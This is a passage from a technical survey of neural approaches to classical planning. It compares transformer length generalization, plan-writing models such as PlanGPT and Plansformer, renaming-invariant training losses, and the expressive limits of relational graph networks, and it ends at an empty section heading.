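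Real training uses a sample of inputs and does not search for the simplest network. The proof also uses a step function and the function 1/x inside the network, which ordinary feed-forward layers can only approximate. It covers networks with absolute positional encodings or none, but not rotary encodings, and it assumes that the network answers without writing out intermediate steps.

The theorem does not give the length at which success begins. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that bounds on this length are not computable for C-RASP in general, although bounds exist for a version with limited precision. A transformer trained on plans of 50 actions could therefore fail on plans of 100 without contradicting the theorem.

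### Tests on three domains

Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The networks used the GPT-2 architecture with eight layers and one learned vector per position. Half of the plans in each data set were valid, so guessing would score 50%.

Each of the three domains came in two versions. In Colors, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. One version is well-formed and the other is general STRIPS. In Heavy Grippers, a robot moves balls between rooms. Moving charges its battery, and dropping a ball or picking up a heavy one drains it. One version is well-formed and the other is delete-free. Lights Out is the puzzle, played on a five-by-five grid. One version uses conditional effects and the other is well-formed.

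For Colors and Heavy Grippers, longer plans normally come with more objects. To separate the two changes, Sarrof and colleagues also varied one while holding the other fixed. These are the results for Colors, where bags and colours both count as objects:

| Test plans in Colors | Well-formed | General STRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% |
| 100 actions, 14 objects | 99.98% | 71.7% |
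| 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 141–160 actions, 15 objects | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 161–180 actions, 15 objects | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% |

The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on both versions for plans of the lengths used in training. It took longer to learn the STRIPS version, and one of the four training runs on that version failed and was left out. Because the two versions differ only in whether they allow actions that change nothing, comparing them gives the clearest support for the theory. The drop in accuracy with more objects also fits the flip-flop explanation, because more actions on other bags and colours then come between the decisive action and the end of the plan. However, all the invalid plans in Colors miss the goal, so this test does not show whether the network can detect an inapplicable action.

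The invalid plans in Heavy Grippers include some that end with an inapplicable action:

| Test plans in Heavy Grippers | Well-formed | Delete-free |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, 81–100 objects | 100% | 99.5% |
| 100 actions, 101–120 objects | 100% | 98.2% |
| 100 actions, 121–140 objects | 100% | 96.2% |
| 140–159 actions, 140 objects | 100% | 100% |
| 160–179 actions, 140 objects | 100% | 98.3% |
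| 180–199 actions, 140 objects | 98.1% | 90.1% |

The first three rows are weaker evidence of generalization to new object counts than they appear, because most of their tests use object counts within the range seen in training. The data-generation rule gives a training plan of 100 actions between about 74 and 129 objects. The last three rows do show generalization to longer plans, with some decline in the delete-free version.

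In Lights Out, the network never did better than chance with conditional effects, even on plans of the lengths it was trained on, so it failed to learn the task, let alone generalize to longer plans.

The well-formed version of Lights Out replaces each press with several actions, one for every on–off pattern of the light and its neighbours. A corner light has 2³ = 8 such actions, an edge light 16 and an interior light 32, making 512 in total. The network's accuracy on this version was nearly perfect at all lengths. Sarrof and colleagues take this as evidence that rewriting a domain in well-formed terms can make it learnable.

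But a network could get every answer in the test data right by reading only the final action. In a valid plan, the last press must turn off every remaining light, so its action name always has the pattern "all on". Each invalid plan is a copy of a valid one in which the last press is replaced by a press of a different light. On this grid, no light's neighbourhood lies entirely inside another's, so the replacement always affects at least one light that was off, and its name never has the pattern "all on". Invalid plans with a change earlier in the sequence would better test whether the network tracks the lights.

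### Why softmax networks failed on Blocksworld traces

These results seem to conflict with those of Núñez-Molina and colleagues, whose softmax transformers did badly on long Blocksworld traces while the stick-breaking version succeeded. Blocksworld is well-formed, and counting should be especially easy in their format because each ground action is a single token. Their softmax transformers also failed in Ferry, which Sarrof and colleagues explicitly classify as well-formed. The theorem allows for these failures because it guarantees success only beyond some unknown length and with idealized training, but it does not explain why one set of ordinary transformers generalized and the other did not.

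The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Plan verification | Blocksworld and other action traces |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | One learned vector per position | Sinusoidal or rotary |
| Shifted positions in training | Probably, as a side effect of packing | None described |
| Longest plans in training and testing | 100 and 200 actions | 50 and 200 (200 and 400 in the large maze) |
| Labels in training | One verdict per plan | One label per action |
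| Counted as correct if | The verdict is right | Every judgement in the trace is right |
| Saved network chosen by | Accuracy on separate validation plans, some of them long | Accuracy on the training traces |

Strict scoring explains at most part of the gap. A Blocksworld trace with 200 actions requires about 300 judgements, including those for set-up and test tokens, so an error rate of one in a thousand would cause a quarter of such traces to be marked wrong. But the stick-breaking network did well under the same scoring, and the softmax networks made enough mistakes on long Blocksworld traces to ruin the rules extracted from those networks.

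The length ratio alone does not explain the difference either. It was four in Blocksworld and two in both the verification experiments and the large maze, yet the softmax networks still did badly in the large maze.

Positions are a more likely cause. Sarrof and colleagues packed many training examples one after another into blocks of 4,096 tokens. If the position numbers continued from one example to the next, this in effect shifted each example by a random amount. Their networks' success on longer plans suggests that the numbering did continue, since the vectors for later positions would otherwise have been untrained. Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe no such shifts, so their sinusoidal network could have learned rules tied to the positions in its training examples.

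Their scores also suggest that the networks fail at positions beyond those seen in training. The sinusoidal network's 24% in Blocksworld roughly matches the share of test traces no longer than those in training. A limit on the number of state changes would have produced a lower score, well under a fifth, because about half of the actions in the training traces were inapplicable and a trace of 50 actions therefore contained only about 25 changes. This evidence is indirect, because an overall score does not show which traces the network got wrong. It is also weaker for the rotary network, which did somewhat better and which the theory does not cover.

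Nobody has tested how the labels or the method of choosing the saved network affect generalization. Labels for every action give the network more information than a single verdict on the whole trace, but they might also lead it to learn shortcuts that work only in short traces. Choosing a network by its accuracy on long plans could favour one that counts over one that relies on positions, even if both do equally well on short plans.

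Two further experiments on the same Blocksworld traces would help separate these explanations. One is to train the sinusoidal network with randomly shifted positions. The other is to train a softmax network without positional encodings, which should be able to learn to count in this format because it never needs to look back a fixed number of tokens.

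## Training transformers to write plans when object names are arbitrary

A network that can recognize a valid plan may not be able to write one. Researchers usually train a transformer to write plans by giving it problems paired with plans from an ordinary planner, and it learns to predict the next token of each plan. Arbitrary object names make this harder, because the training data includes only a few of the many possible ways to name the objects in each problem, and the network has to plan correctly under all of them.

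### Plansformer and PlanGPT

Pallagani and colleagues built Plansformer in 2022 from CodeT5, a language model pre-trained on eight programming languages. For each of four domains, they generated 18,000 problems, found shortest plans with the planner Fast Downward, and trained a separate model on 14,400 of the problems and their plans. Plansformer wrote valid plans for 90% of the remaining 3,600 problems in Blocksworld, 85% in Towers of Hanoi, 83% in Grippers (with several robots) and 77% in Driverlog. Without this training, CodeT5 averaged 0.6%.

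The Blocksworld problems had only two to five blocks, and the goal in the published examples is a complete arrangement of the blocks. If this is true of all the problems, there are only 2,373 different ones once names are ignored. The 18,000 problems must then include many renamed copies, and most test problems probably had a renamed copy in the training data. Plansformer also solved 66% of another group's Blocksworld problems, which used different block names. Pallagani and colleagues count this as a success because GPT-3 solved 0.6%, but renaming the blocks would not affect a planner that ignored names. The two problem sets may also differ in other ways.

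PlanGPT, from 2024, uses the architecture of the language model GPT-2 but starts from random weights. Rossetti and colleagues put its size at about 83 million parameters, and Fritzsche and colleagues at 117 million. For each domain, Rossetti and colleagues trained a model on 63,000 problems, with up to four plans per problem generated by the planner LPG. The problems had up to 20 blocks, which made them much larger than Plansformer's.

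Next-token prediction penalizes a valid plan if it differs from the example plan. Rossetti and colleagues therefore stopped training when the share of valid plans stopped improving, rather than when the prediction loss on separate problems did. In Depots, a domain about moving crates, this raised coverage from 72.9% to 78.7%, even though the prediction loss got worse during the extra training.

These are PlanGPT's original results in five of its eight domains:

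| Domain | Generated problems, one plan each | Generated problems, ten sampled plans each | Competition problems, ten sampled plans each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall | 94.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Floortile | 94.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Driverlog | 68.4% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Logistics | 66.1% | 77.3% | 53.3% |

Plansformer solved only 11% of the competition problems in Blocksworld and 5% in Driverlog. Rossetti and colleagues suspected that its training problems were too small, so they retrained CodeT5 on their own data for Driverlog and Logistics. The retrained model still solved only 5% in Driverlog, and 30% in Logistics, so the size of the training problems was not the only cause of the poor results.

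### Repairing invalid plans

In *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies*, Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues passed PlanGPT's invalid plans to LPG, which can search for a valid plan starting from a faulty one. They gave LPG either the whole plan or a shortened version, which usually ended just before the first inapplicable action.

They tested this on the problems that PlanGPT had failed in Depots, Driverlog, Logistics and Satellite. LPG solved at least 99.8% of them in each domain with the shortened plans and at least 99.5% without PlanGPT, so the main benefit was speed. The average time to find the best plan fell from 170 to 101 seconds in Driverlog and from 129 to 85 in Depots, but rose from 15 to 19 in Satellite. Starting from the whole plan was worse, and coverage in Driverlog fell to 87.4%, because LPG did poorly on long plans that contained several faults.

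The combined system's high coverage is therefore mostly evidence of what LPG can do, except in Floortile, where the combination solved 20 problems that neither system could solve alone. *R-PlanGPT*, by Tummolo, Chiari and colleagues, presents a demonstration version that still has PlanGPT's limit on the number of objects.

### Testing on larger problems with random names

Fritzsche and colleagues found that 1,931 of PlanGPT's 6,231 Visitall test problems also appear in its training data, as do all but one of the 2,419 different initial states in the test set. They did not check the other domains. PlanGPT's Visitall coverage also fell to zero when they renamed the locations, so its original coverage of 94% is weak evidence that it can navigate an unfamiliar grid.

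For a stricter test, they generated new data in which the main test problems are larger than any training problem:

| Domain | Training problems | Size in training | Size in the main test | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4, 6 or 7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 20 |
| Gripper | 4 | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 16 |
| Visitall | 207 | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 219 |
| Logistics | 12 | 1, 3 or 5 goals | 7–15 goals | 18 |

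They also used a validation set of slightly larger problems, such as Blocksworld with eight blocks, to choose which saved version of each network to test.

Fritzsche and colleagues used only nine training problems, but they treated every reachable state as a possible starting point, and a single seven-block problem has 65,990 reachable states. For each training example, they chose a problem at random, then a distance from the goal, a state at that distance, and a shortest plan from that state. They drew all object names at random from a list of 123, which gives about 360 trillion ways to name seven blocks.

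PlanGPT's architecture solved almost none of the larger problems when trained on this data. This does not contradict the original 99.5% in Blocksworld, because the original training problems had up to 20 blocks. Unlike the original test, the new one measures generalization to larger problems than those in training.

### An encoder without positions and with shared layers

Fritzsche and colleagues designed two models, one that writes plans and one that predicts the distance to the goal, meaning the number of actions still needed. To plan with the distance model, a program computes the state each applicable action would lead to, then takes the action whose resulting state has the lowest predicted distance.

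Both models begin with an encoder in which every atom of the initial state and goal can attend to every other. The encoder's input is the set of atom vectors described earlier, without positional encodings, so the order of the atoms has no effect.

The plan-writing model adds a decoder, which writes action names and objects one at a time while attending to the encoder's output and the plan so far. The decoder has no positional encodings either, so longer plans do not require encodings for positions it never saw in training. It can still infer some information about order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

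The encoder applies the same layer 12 times, and the decoder works the same way. Graph networks for planning inspired this design. Reusing the weights reduces the number of parameters to 16 million for the plan-writing model and 7 million for the distance model.

### A loss that compares two renamed copies

Even with this architecture, the network could still treat block 7 differently from block 40. Fritzsche and colleagues discourage this during training by running each problem through the network twice under different names. In Sussman's anomaly, for example, A, B and C might be 7, 40 and 91 in one copy and 15, 3 and 66 in the other. The training loss has three terms:

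L = w₁·L_pred + w₂·L_att + w₃·L_hid

All three weights are set to 1. L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, which rewards the right plan tokens or the right distance. L_att compares attention:

L_att = (1/B) Σ_α Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − α′ᵢⱼ)²

Here B is the number of problems processed together, and the outer sum covers every attention head in every layer. αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j in one copy, and α′ᵢⱼ is the corresponding weight in the other. If on(C, A) gives clear(C) a weight of 0.6 in one copy and 0.1 in the other, the difference adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum. This term pushes the network to attend to the same facts whatever the objects are called.

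L_hid compares the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers compute for each token:

L_hid = (1/B) Σ_H Σ_l (H⁽ˡ⁾[1…32] − H′⁽ˡ⁾[1…32])²

The sums cover every layer of the encoder and, if there is one, the decoder. Only the first 32 of the 768 numbers for each token have to match. The rest can differ, because the network must retain the actual names to write them in the plan.

Fritzsche and colleagues call this a contrastive loss. Such losses often push unrelated examples apart, but this one only pulls the two copies together. A network could therefore make L_hid zero by setting the 32 numbers to a constant. To prevent this, the distance model makes its prediction from these numbers alone, so they have to contain useful information in the last layer. Sharing weights between layers extends this requirement to the earlier layers, which is why they consider the sharing essential. They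 describe no similar restriction on the output of the plan-writing model, so L_hid may have less effect there.

### Three ways to produce a plan

Fritzsche and colleagues tested three decoding methods, which differ in how much of the planning rules a simulator supplies:

- **Greedy decoding:** The network repeatedly writes its most probable token until it writes the token that ends the plan. It gets no help with preconditions, effects or when to stop.
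- **Applicability-filtered decoding:** A simulator keeps track of the state and blocks every token that cannot lead to an applicable action. If the network begins its plan for Sussman's anomaly with "pick-up", the only block it can write next is B. The simulator ends the plan when the goal is reached.
- **Regrounded decoding:** The simulator also filters actions here, and after each one it gives the network the new state as a fresh problem. The network only ever has to write one action, and it has no record of earlier ones.

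All three methods stop after 500 tokens. The table gives average coverage over three training runs on the larger problems:

| Model and decoding method | Blocksworld | Gripper | Visitall | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGPT, greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PlanGPT, filtered | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PlanGPT, regrounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan-writing model, greedy | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
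| Plan-writing model, filtered | 13% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Plan-writing model, regrounded | 0% | 79% | 64% | 0% |
| Distance model | 5% | 2% | 42% | 0% |

The plan-writing model is clearly better than PlanGPT in Gripper and Visitall, but its lead in Blocksworld is two or three problems out of 20. No model solved any of the larger Logistics problems, a failure that Fritzsche and colleagues link to known limits of graph networks. PlanGPT did better than the plan-writing model on Logistics problems within the range of training sizes, solving 44% against 26% under filtering.

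Gupta and colleagues later ran the published Blocksworld version of Plansformer on the same test sets. It solved all of the five-block problems and none of the problems with nine or more blocks.

When the plan-writing model succeeds, its plans can be very short. For 11 problems that the planner Scorpion could not solve optimally in five hours, regrounded decoding produced shorter plans than the planner LAMA found in two hours, by as many as 18 actions.

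### What filtering shows about preconditions

If filtering raises coverage, the model must have been writing inapplicable actions or ending plans at the wrong point under greedy decoding. In Blocksworld with eight blocks, the plan-writing model solved every problem with greedy decoding, so every action in its plans was applicable. Filtering raised coverage from 17% to 100% in Gripper with nine or ten balls, and from 33% to 93% in Visitall with 18 or 20 cells. The network usually chose useful actions when the simulator limited its options, but it did not reliably follow the rules without that help. These scores don't show how much of the gain comes from blocking inapplicable actions and how much from stopping at the goal.

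Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, counted these kinds of failure separately for the original PlanGPT. They used beam search, which extends the ten most probable partial plans in parallel, and added a validator that discards any plan with an inapplicable action. In Logistics, this raised the share of problems solved from 63.7% to 79.5%, a gain of 1,049 problems. The number of executable plans that missed the goal also rose, from 1,126 to 1,360.

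These figures imply that about 1,280 of the plans written without the validator contained an inapplicable action. On balance, about four in five of these failures became solutions. PlanGPT often gave a useful action a fairly high probability but ranked an inapplicable one above it. Its typical mistake in Logistics is to load a package into a vehicle that is somewhere else, so the precondition it had learned least reliably is that two objects must be in the same place.

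Filtering can also make a network look better at planning than it is. On the larger Visitall grids, the successful filtered plans were about 1.6 times as long as the best known plans. A robot in Visitall can always retrace its steps, and a visited cell stays visited, so the robot can wander until it has covered the grid even if the network no longer tracks its route.

Regrounded decoding removes the need to track the state over a long plan. The large gains in Gripper and Visitall suggest that tracking the state was the plan-writing model's main difficulty in those domains. But in Blocksworld with eight blocks, regrounding reduced coverage from 100% to zero. Fritzsche and colleagues do not explain this result, but loops are a likely cause. If the network picks up a block and then puts it back, it receives the same state as before and makes the same choices again.

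### How much the loss contributes

Fritzsche and colleagues also trained both models without the two comparison terms. For the plan-writing model, the table shows the best decoding method in each case:

| Larger problems solved | Plan-writing, with loss | Plan-writing, without | Distance, with loss | Distance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Gripper | 79% | 85% | 2% | 4% |
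| Visitall | 64% | 47% | 42% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loss clearly improved plan writing only in Visitall, and even there the difference is comparable to the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement over PlanGPT therefore seems to come from the new architecture. Adding the loss to PlanGPT also did little to help it solve larger problems. In Visitall, its filtered coverage rose from 14% to 42% on the validation set, but only from 2% to 4% on the larger grids.

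The loss made more difference to distance prediction. Fritzsche and colleagues suggest this is because the distance to the goal depends on the whole problem, while the next action often depends on a small part of it. In Gripper, a network can choose a ball to pick up without considering most of the others, but it needs to count them all to predict the distance.

Training was also much more stable with the loss. Across all experiments, 19 runs diverged without it, meaning that the training loss suddenly jumped and stayed high or became undefined. Only one run diverged with it. Four of the 19 used the same setting and random seed, so there were closer to 16 separate failures, which is still a large difference.

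This instability makes the loss's benefit for distance prediction harder to interpret. Without the loss, all nine distance models for Blocksworld, Visitall and Logistics diverged. None diverged in Gripper, where the loss did not improve coverage. The loss may therefore help mainly by preventing failed training runs. The new architecture may also cause some of the instability, since PlanGPT, which does not share weights between layers, never diverged with or without the loss.

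The loss appears to matter more when there are more possible names. Fritzsche and colleagues trained distance models for Visitall with lists of 30 and 123 names. With 30 names, the models reached a low prediction error with or without the loss, although the loss made them learn faster and reduced the final error slightly. With 123 names, only the models trained with the loss reached a low error. The loss therefore makes it practical to choose a long list of names before training.

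The loss only encourages a network to ignore names, whereas some newer architectures guarantee that it does. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, make one copy of the input for each name, mark that name in its copy, and replace all the others with the same placeholder. Because the network processes every copy with the same weights, renaming objects only changes the order of the copies. The network can also accept new names without further training. Işık and Li tested it on copying and logic tasks, not on planning. Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026), in *GADAR*, achieve the same guarantee for planning with a graph network, and extend it to the names of predicates and actions.

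## What graph networks show about the relations a policy needs

Object names can't affect a graph network's output because the network never receives them. It keeps one vector for each object and updates these vectors through the atoms that connect the objects. Reordering the atoms doesn't change the output either, and the same trained weights work for any number of objects.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, adapted such a network, called a relational graph network, to planning from an earlier design for constraint problems. It outputs one number, V(s), which estimates how far state s is from the goal. To plan, a program moves to whichever possible next state has the lowest V, as with Fritzsche and colleagues' distance model. The program applies the rules, so a high planning score shows only that the network ranks states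 well.

### One round of messages

For Sussman's anomaly, the network receives the six atoms of the initial state plus goal_on(A, B) and goal_on(B, C). Each predicate p has its own small feed-forward network, MLPₚ. For an atom p(o₁, …, oₘ), it takes the vectors of the objects in the atom and computes one message for each of them:

(m₁, …, mₘ) = MLPₚ(f(o₁), …, f(oₘ))

Each object then combines its incoming messages, using either their sum or a smooth version of their maximum. Another network, the same for all objects, computes the new vector:

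f′(o) = MLP_U(f(o), combined messages to o)

Suppose the three blocks start with identical vectors. In the first round, they receive these messages:

| Block | From the state | From the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | on(C, A), as the lower block; ontable(A) | goal_on(A, B), as the upper block |
| B | ontable(B); clear(B) | goal_on(A, B), as the lower block; goal_on(B, C), as the upper block |
| C | on(C, A), as the upper block; clear(C) | goal_on(B, C), as the lower block |

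Handempty contains no objects, so it produces no message, but the hand is empty exactly when no block receives a message from holding.

The three vectors can now differ. A's vector can record that a block is on A, but nothing else about that block, because C's vector was still identical to the others when the network computed the message. In the second round, on(C, A) carries information from C's new vector, so A's vector can also record that the block on A is clear and that the goal puts another block on top of that one. Each round brings in information from one atom further away. After the last round, usually the thirtieth, the network transforms each object's vector, adds the results and computes V from the sum.

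### What two variables can express

The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard way to check whether two graphs differ, works in nearly the same way as a graph network. It gives each vertex a starting colour, then repeatedly recolours it based on its current colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the final colour counts differ, so do the graphs. If the counts match, the graphs may still differ, but no graph network that passes messages along the same edges can tell them apart.

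Horčík and Šír (2024) explain in *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains* that the test fails to separate two graphs exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of C2, which is first-order logic with only two variables, plus quantifiers that count, such as "there are at least three x".

A formula can reuse its variables, so two are enough to describe a long chain. For example, this formula is true of a block x with at least two blocks above it:

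∃y (on(y, x) ∧ ∃x on(x, y))

The inner ∃x reuses x for the higher block, so the formula can no longer refer to the original block. This doesn't matter here, but it prevents C2 from checking whether a chain returns to its starting point. Horčík and Šír note that C2 can describe a path of any length, but no cycle longer than two.

Logistics needs such a cycle. A truck should unload package p if the truck t is at the package's destination c:

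∃t ∃c (in(p, t) ∧ at(t, c) ∧ goal_at(p, c))

The formula needs p, t and c at the same time, so it belongs to C3, the version with three variables. A formula with two variables can only express that p is in a truck at the destination of some package, not necessarily p.

*Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of states in which this matters. There are two cities, each with one location, a truck and an airplane. Package 1 must go to city 1 and package 2 to city 2. If each package is in the truck at its own destination, two unload actions reach the goal. If the packages are in each other's trucks, the shortest plan has eight actions.

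In both states, every package is in one truck, every truck holds one package, and every city is the destination of one package. The first state contains two loops of three objects (package, truck, city) and the second contains one loop of six, but each object's surroundings look the same in both. A relational graph network whose objects start with identical vectors must therefore output the same V for both states.

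Drexler and colleagues searched all reachable states of small instances in 18 domains and variants for pairs of states that really differ but that the colouring test cannot distinguish. They found none in 11 of the 18. A stronger test, which colours pairs of objects and has the power of C3, distinguished all differing states in all 18. Indistinguishable states were rare even where they occurred, with 131 conflicts among about 38,000 distinct states in Logistics.

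Horčík and Šír sampled states from larger instances and got different results. Drexler and colleagues report that the pair found conflicts in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples, but none in Logistics or Blocksworld. Sampling can miss rare conflicts, while an exhaustive search of small instances misses conflicts that arise only with more objects.

### Which domains carried over to larger instances

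In their first experiments, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks on exact distances to the goal, using problems whose goal was a single atom. The test problems had more objects; in Visitall, for example, training problems had at most 102 objects and test problems had between 171 and 326. With the smooth maximum, the networks solved all 306 test problems across 11 tasks, 300 of them with a shortest plan. With sums, which in principle preserve more information, they failed to solve 36.

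The six longer plans were all in Rovers, where each vehicle has its own map and the atom can-traverse(r, x, y) connects three objects. To isolate the cause, Ståhlberg and colleagues designed a domain in which robot vacuum cleaners must reach a dirty spot. The network found a shortest plan for all 20 test problems when the robots shared one map, but for only one when each robot had its own. With at most five robots, it still found a shortest plan for only four, so separate maps were the main difficulty, as the theory predicted.

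Logistics caused no trouble in these experiments, probably because only one package had a destination. "The package with a goal" and "the destination" therefore each referred to a single object, so two variables were enough.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, moved on to standard problems with full goals. They also no longer required V to equal the exact distance. It was enough that every non-goal state had a successor whose V was at least one lower, and that V stayed between the true distance and twice that distance. These are the numbers of larger test problems solved:

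| Domain | Always moving to the lowest V | Same, but never revisiting a state |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Delivery (carrying objects across a grid) | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gripper | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Visitall | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Reward (collecting rewards in a grid) | 3 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools along a corridor) | 24 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
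| Logistics | 0 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

The Logistics plans in the last column were about ten times as long as the shortest ones, so most of the network's actions made no progress, and it reached the goal by chance.

The Blocksworld and Gripper tests match those of Fritzsche and colleagues in number and range of sizes, but Fritzsche and colleagues' distance model solved only 5% of the problems in Blocksworld and 2% in Gripper. Part of this gap may come from the training target. When Ståhlberg and colleagues penalized any departure from exact distances, their network's Blocksworld coverage fell from 100% to zero. Shortest plans are hard to find in Blocksworld, so a network may not be able to learn a rule for exact distances that works at every size. But in Gripper the graph network still solved 75% of the problems with this stricter target, so the target cannot explain most of the difference there.

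### How many layers a policy needs

The networks failed on Reward and Spanner because of distance. If information travels one atom per round, a network with 30 rounds cannot compute the length of an arbitrarily long path.

Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, treat this limit and the limit on variables together. They describe a network by its depth (the number of layers) and its breadth (the largest number of objects that can share one vector). Breadth corresponds to the number of variables in a formula.

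Their proofs turn a backward search into a network. Suppose the goal is clear(B) and A is on B. The last action must be unstack(A, B), so the search first makes A clear and then frees the hand. While freeing the hand, it must not put anything back on A. The width k is the largest number of conditions that the search must protect in this way, which is one in this example. If a problem's subgoals can be achieved in a suitable order, its shortest plan has T actions and its predicates have at most β arguments, then a network of this size is enough to choose the actions:

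depth proportional to T, breadth (k + 1)β

For goals with a single atom, Mao and colleagues find that constant breadth is enough in Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper, Rovers and an elevator domain, but not in Sokoban. Constant depth is enough only in Gripper. In the other domains, the networks need more layers as the number of objects grows, although a network can learn a shortcut for some problems.

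In a simplified Logistics domain with trucks and one-way roads, networks were trained on problems with fewer than ten cities. A three-layer network solved every test problem with 10 cities, 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose number of layers grew with the number of cities solved all the test problems. In Blocksworld, where the task was to clear one block, three layers were enough to solve every problem, since moving clear blocks to the table at random eventually works. But with 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 actions on average, against 3.5 for the deeper one, a difference that coverage (the share of problems solved) does not measure.

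*Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) lists these limits among the field's open problems, because learning methods still fail in many domains that have efficient solutions.

### Adding relations and pairs of objects

Adding the missing relations to the input is one way around both limits. For Logistics, Ståhlberg and colleagues added four kinds of derived atoms, including one that gives the location of a package inside a truck. The three-object check then needs only two variables, because the new atom connects the package directly to a location. When the program avoided repeated states, coverage rose from 17 to all 28 problems, but the plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones. When it did not avoid them, coverage rose only from zero to four. The derived atoms made a correct policy easier to express, but the network did not fully learn one.

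The repair worked better in Spanner. Ståhlberg and colleagues added an atom for every pair of locations where one can be reached from the other, so that the network could find a distance by counting locations instead of following a path. With these atoms, a network with two layers solved every problem in a reduced test set, while a network with ten layers solved a third without them. However, 100 locations can require up to 10,000 extra atoms.

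Derived atoms require someone to know which relations are missing. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) avoids this by giving each ordered pair of objects its own vector. If the state contains in(p, t) and at(t, c), the method adds an atom that links the pairs (p, t), (t, c) and (p, c). The vector for (p, c) can then record that package p is at c. It also receives the message from goal_at(p, c), so the network can check whether the package has arrived. Using triples would be a more direct way to reach C3, but fifty objects form 125,000 triples, compared with 2,500 pairs.

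In these tests, all policies avoided repeated states:

| Domain | Single objects | Pairs | Pairs with linking atoms | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 50% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Grid | 45% | 60% | 75% | 5% |
| Visitall with x and y coordinates | 25% | 75% | 100% | 15% |
| Gripper | 100% | 100% | 61% | 22% |

In Logistics, pairs alone did not help, so the improvement came from the linking atoms. In the vacuum cleaner problems, pairs alone were enough. All three networks solved all 20 problems, but the original network used 4,317 actions in total, compared with 183 with pairs and 192 with pairs and linking atoms. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the drop in Gripper to the large number of extra messages, which slowed training, rather than to expressive power.

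The Edge Transformer also keeps a vector for each pair and combines pairs through attention. It has the full expressive power of C3 but did worst in all four domains. A network that can represent a good policy therefore won't necessarily learn one that works on larger problems.

### The correction of 2025

Ståhlberg and colleagues had assumed that their network could represent the C2 formulas they wrote for each domain. Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, shows that this is false in general. The counterexample uses a formula that is true when some goal atom has not been achieved:

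∃x ∃y (goal_q(x, y) ∧ ¬q(x, y))

The goal for two objects, a and b, is q(a, b) and q(b, a). One state contains q(a, a) and q(b, b), so the formula is true and the goal is two actions away. The other state contains q(a, b) and q(b, a), so the goal holds and the formula is false.

In both states, each object occurs once as the first argument of q and once as the second, and the same is true of goal_q. If a and b start with the same vector, they receive the same messages in both states and end the round with equal vectors, so the network's output is the same for both states after any number of rounds. Chen also trained a network on just these two states, with target values of 2 and 0. The loss never fell below 1, the lowest possible loss for a network that gives both states the same output.

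The network computes separate messages for q and goal_q, so an object's vector can record that it has a partner under each predicate, but not that the two partners are the same object. In Blocksworld, too, if the goal is A on B and C on D, the network cannot distinguish the goal state from one with A on D and C on B.

The earlier measurements remain valid, as do the failures that the theory predicted, because a network less expressive than C2 also has C2's limitations. This counterexample also doesn't affect the tests with single-atom goals. With only goal_on(A, B), the first round marks A and B as different from all other blocks, and the second can detect whether A is on the marked block.

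We can no longer infer that a network can represent a value function from the fact that the function can be written in C2. The perfect Blocksworld score with full goals therefore needs another explanation. The problematic states may simply be rare, since Drexler and colleagues found only 27 conflicts between states at different distances among about 110,000 distinct states. The starting vectors may also explain the score. In the 2021 and 2022 experiments, half of each vector was random, which can separate a from b. But *Return to Tradition* (2024) points out that theorems about random starting values do not guarantee generalization, and the 2024 network starts from zeros.

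Changing the input can fix this fault. Drexler and colleagues marked each goal atom as true or false in the current state. This removed every conflict in Ferry and every conflict in Blocksworld between states at different distances, but 94 of the 131 in Logistics remained. In the swapped-package example, both goals are false in both states, so the marks do not help tell the states apart. Chen instead recommends graphs in which each edge carries all the predicates that connect two objects, so that the network receives q and goal_q together.

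*Return to Tradition* replaces the neural network with the colouring test. It counts how many vertices receive each colour and gives these counts, called Weisfeiler–Leman features, to a classical learning method. On the graph it uses, these features can separate the same problems as a graph network, and strictly more than the relational networks of Ståhlberg and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues use such features in their transition models.

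### What carries over to transformers

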